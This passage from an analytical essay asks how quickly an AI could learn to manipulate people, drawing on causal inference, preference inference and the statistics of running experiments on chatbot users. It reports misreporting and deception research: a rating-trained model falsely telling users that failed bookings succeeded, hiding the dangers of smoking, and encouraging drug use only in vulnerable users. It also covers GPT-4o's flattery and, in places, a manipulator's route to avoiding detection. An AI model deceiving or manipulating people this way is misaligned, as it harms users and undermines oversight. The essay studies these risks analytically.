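| Strangers | 10 of 200 gave (5%) | 40 of 800 gave (5%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 1,000 gave (17%) | 80 of 1,000 gave (8%) |

The choice of letter made no difference, but a system that saw only the totals would conclude that emotional letters work twice as well. The charity sent most of them to past donors, who were more likely to give anyway. Even a letter that discouraged giving could look effective in these records. If the emotional letter had reduced giving to 18 percent among past donors and 4 percent among strangers, 15.2 percent of its recipients would still have given, compared with 8 percent for the other letter.

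If the charity sent two million letters in the same proportions, it would reach the same wrong answer with more confidence. It could get the right answer by tossing a coin to decide which letter each person receives. About half the past donors and half the strangers would then get each letter, and both letters would earn about 12.5 percent.

Sometimes an analyst can reach this answer without an experiment. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a case like this one:

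P(gives | do(letter)) = Σ_z P(gives | letter, z) P(z).

Here *z* is whether someone has given before, and "do" means that the charity chooses the letter, rather than learning which one a person got. Half the people are past donors, so the result for either letter is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. But the formula works only if the charity recorded who had given before and nothing else affected both the choice of letter and the giving. If the staff also sent emotional letters to expensive addresses without recording it, the answer would be wrong and no one could tell from the records.

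Advertisers have this problem. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Brett Gordon and colleagues checked whether statistical methods could reproduce the results of 15 Facebook advertising experiments, with 500 million observations of users, without using the randomisation. The methods often failed, even after adjusting for a lot of information about the users.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

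The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge. The lowest is seeing, which is enough to notice that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss. The second is doing, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if a shop doubles its price. Old sales figures may not be enough to predict that, because the shop may have raised prices before only when goods were scarce. The third is imagining what would have happened otherwise, for example whether a woman who gave after the emotional letter would have given after the plain one. Even an experiment can't show that for her, because she can receive only one of the two letters first.

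A manipulator mainly needs the second level. The third would also be useful, because two letters can both earn 12.5 percent even if one wins over some people and repels just as many others.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. An analyst can answer them only by adding assumptions about what causes what, as with the charity's formula. Pearl concluded that systems which learn from passive data cannot work out the effects of actions, "regardless of how big the data". He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine could predict what would happen if a government tried something new, such as banning cigarettes. Yet language models now forecast the results of experiments they have never seen, often quite accurately.

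### Learning to experiment by reading

Pearl's argument applies only partly to text, because text records what happened when people did things. A system that reads about a drug trial didn't run the trial, but the results still come from an experiment, as do the clicks on Upworthy's headlines. A passive record can therefore contain knowledge of the second level if somebody else intervened.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further and asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from records alone. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A second program learned only by imitating records of the expert.

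In those records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then put the second program in new worlds where D had a strong effect on E and asked it to increase E. It ran its own experiments, found the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as following correlations. In another test, with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen. It still had to act in the new worlds, because watching was not enough.

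Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, the model from Lee's essay, which had learned only by predicting text. In a word game, it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object won a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature as the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning, which are common in human writing.

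So a system could learn from books how fundraisers compare letters, then compare its own. The third premise is right that somebody has to try a new approach on people to be sure how they respond, but the system can learn the method beforehand. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their worlds were tiny, and that learning by acting is often more efficient than learning from records. People are also harder to experiment on than five variables, because they remember earlier experiments and tell one another about them.

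### What people want and how they err

No amount of watching can establish what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every situation cannot tell which combination of wants and mistakes produced her behaviour.

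In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and stays in. Two opposite goals could explain her choice. She may want the money and think that Bob's cards are probably worse, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have been convinced by his confidence that his cards are better.

Watching Alice play other hands would normally settle the matter, but only because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Without that assumption, an observer could claim that she always wants the reverse of what she seems to want and is very bad at getting it. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* produce her behaviour, then so do −*p* and −*R*. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that Alice wants nothing and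 just behaves the way she does.

A manipulator usually doesn't need to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. If it can predict that a clerk will approve a form late on a Friday, it doesn't need to know whether she wants to go home or has misread the rules. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full description of someone's behaviour includes how she acts when manipulated or coerced. In an appendix, they use the separation between wants and mistakes to distinguish manipulation from help. Roughly, a system manipulates someone if it leads her to act in ways that serve her own wants badly. To help the clerk, a system therefore needs to know what she wants, which it can ignore if it only has to get her signature.

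Real manipulators don't know what their targets would do in every situation, though, so a theory of what a target wants helps them predict behavior in new ones. If the clerk approved the form because she was in a hurry, the trick may fail when she has more time. If she misread the rules, it may work until somebody corrects her. The manipulator needs a theory that predicts such differences, but it doesn't have to be right about what she wants.

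### Learning manipulation from ratings

Training can also teach a system how to influence people without giving it a theory of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users gave each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the training made highly rated replies more likely. The model had already been through safety training, and nobody told it to manipulate anyone.

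The model still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of travelling instead. In another setting, it learned to leave out the dangers of things like smoking when a user was wondering whether to start.

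The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use, and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 percent from descriptions of their backgrounds, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

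The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model became more likely to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The simulated users were themselves language models, mostly Llama-3-8B again, with instructions on how to rate. The trained model therefore learned what earned high ratings from simulated users, which may not earn them from real people. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users probably do reward bad advice, and that such a minority was enough to produce the effect. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right.

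### The GPT-4o update

In a milder case involving a real product, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It thought other changes, including ones to the model's memory of users, may have contributed too.

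OpenAI had tested the new version before the launch on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company trusted the users and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

The episode supports both sides. Ratings from ordinary users helped teach a model to please people in ways its developer had not intended, and none of those users had to agree to train it to flatter. But flattery is a crude form of manipulation, and the model may already have been able to flatter and only done it more. People also noticed within days. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment might have escaped notice for longer, because it behaved well with 98 percent of its users.

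### How long an experiment takes

How slow is learning from people? Suppose a system wants to know which of two messages gets more people to say yes, and the true rates are 50 and 52 percent. A small test could easily miss the difference or get it backwards. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 percent chance of seeing one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed for each message is then about

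n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for the chosen 5 and 80 percent. For 50 and 52 percent, the result is about 9,800, so the whole test takes roughly 20,000 people.

OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If they arrived evenly through the week, about 2,000 new people would arrive every second. A telephone fundraiser would need months or years to speak to that many.

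| Yes rates | People needed per message | Time for enough users to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | Under a second |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | About 10 seconds |
| 50% and 50.5% | 157,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| 50% and 50.1% | 3.9 million | Just over an hour |

Most tests would take longer because few users would be discussing the right subject. If only one user in 10,000 raised it each week, the 20,000-person test would take a little over a day, plus the length of the conversations. A company could also run many tests at once, but it would need to repeat them to rule out chance results. If it compared 60,000 pairs of equally good messages, about 3,000 pairs would show a difference by chance.

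The calculation describes what OpenAI could do. A chatbot could not run such tests by itself, because a model in one conversation has no access to the others. It would need control over the company's experiments or help from someone who had it. A system that had escaped from its developer would start with no users and would have to find people to test, for example by sending emails that most recipients would ignore.

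People who already use a chatbot volunteer personal information. MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, by Liesl Yearsley, describes her years running Cognea, a company that made chatbots before modern language models existed. She says that users told the chatbots about their love lives and even gave them their passwords, and that the company could double sales at will. She gives no data for the sales claim, and her argument rests on her own firm's success. But if people confided in those simple programs, an AI today may not have to work hard to get them to talk.

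### What more users cannot speed up

Lee's critics also argued that a machine could learn quickly by doing many things at once. In the comments on Understanding AI, one reader imagined millions of copies of an AI working day and night towards a shared goal. Someone, apparently Lee, replied that a million AIs might design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Another reader pointed out that engineers don't learn to build skyscrapers by watching prototypes fall down, because they can use the results of past tests. Conversations are much easier to run in parallel than rocket launches, but running more of them doesn't make any single person respond sooner.

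This matters most when the outcome comes late. A system learning how to keep an official loyal for five years has to wait five years for the result, whether it tries its method on one official or a million. It could use an early sign, such as how warmly she writes after a month, but that can mislead. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Williams and colleagues trained their model to plan for ratings up to ten steps ahead, but the training was unstable and produced little more manipulation than planning one or two steps ahead. They expect better methods to change that.

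Some decisions are also too rare to test. Perhaps only 30 people in a decade decide whether to shut down a national power grid during an attack. Even if a manipulator tried an approach on all 30 without raising an alarm, it could not be confident that the approach was safe. An approach that raises an alarm 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) of going unnoticed in all 30 attempts. Many volunteers could act out the decision, but they would know the shutdown was not real.

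If the plan depends on one particular person, the manipulator can't compare two messages by trying each on a different half of its audience. It can rehearse on people like her, and it can learn from her answers as they talk. Twenty honest answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle distinguish about a million possibilities. But a failed attempt changes her. If she refuses a bribe, she becomes suspicious, and what the manipulator learned from the refusal may no longer predict how she will respond.

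Large experiments also give more people the chance to notice something wrong. If each of 20,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting something odd, the chance of at least one report is about 86 percent. But one complaint may get lost among thousands of others, and a test of which greeting gets more replies wouldn't look suspicious. The risk of detection is greatest when the system practises the harmful act, such as asking strangers for passwords. Lee's point about suspicious employees holds up well here, because speed increases that risk. If the system asks everyone within a week, they can all talk about it at the same time.

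### Who keeps the conversations

Later models learn from a chatbot's conversations only if the developer keeps them and trains on them. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Anthropic adopted this default in August 2025, when it began asking users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on their chats. The setting was on unless they changed it, and Anthropic extended storage to five years for those who agreed. OpenAI also let consumers opt out. Both companies excluded business customers' conversations by default, so these policies gave them far more evidence of how people talk at home than of how a finance department approves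 a payment.

Newer products can pick up some of what typed chat leaves out, such as pauses and tone of voice. According to The Free Press Journal, 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice features, which include dictation, each week. OpenAI also sells personal agents called dots. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot runs all the time, can watch a user's email and calendar, and can sign in to websites with permission. OpenAI plans to let dots take notes in meetings.

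An agent like this can see whether a man who promised to cancel his gym membership did so, whereas a chatbot has to rely on what he tells it. It can also see how his colleagues write to him, although they never agreed to use it. Even if OpenAI doesn't train on any of this, an agent that has read ten years of someone's email has much of the private knowledge that Lee thought a machine would lack.

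### What a body would add

None of this requires a body. People learn less than they tend to think from physical signs such as a blush or a glance at the door. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with 24,483 participants in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people could tell lies from truths only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. They were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see. A machine might notice physical signs that people miss, but it could look for them in video.

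Wearable cameras record everyday life from closer up. For *Ego4D* (2022), Kristen Grauman and colleagues collected 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries who wore cameras while they cooked, worked or met friends. The tasks they set for AI systems included identifying who was looking at the wearer or talking to them. The collection was large for its kind, but it amounts to less than eight months of one person's waking life, whereas reading a language model's training text would take a person thousands of years. Smart glasses could supply far more video. Meta told the news site TechCrunch in 2024 that it could train on any image that users in the United States and Canada asked its glasses to analyse.

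Cameras still only record what people do, so their footage can mislead a manipulator in the same way as the charity's records. A robot could also act, for example by standing nearer to some people than to others or knocking on doors with two different greetings, and observe what happened. Household robots have begun to gather this kind of experience. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. When NEO can't do a chore, its owner can let a company employee control it remotely and see through its cameras.

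Learning this way is slow, as the fourth premise says. A robot that visited 50 homes a day would need 400 days to run the 20,000-person test that ChatGPT could run on its users in seconds. A hundred robots could do it in four days, but people would notice them. A system with money could get the same information less conspicuously by hiring canvassers, giving each a script chosen at random and asking them to write down what people said.
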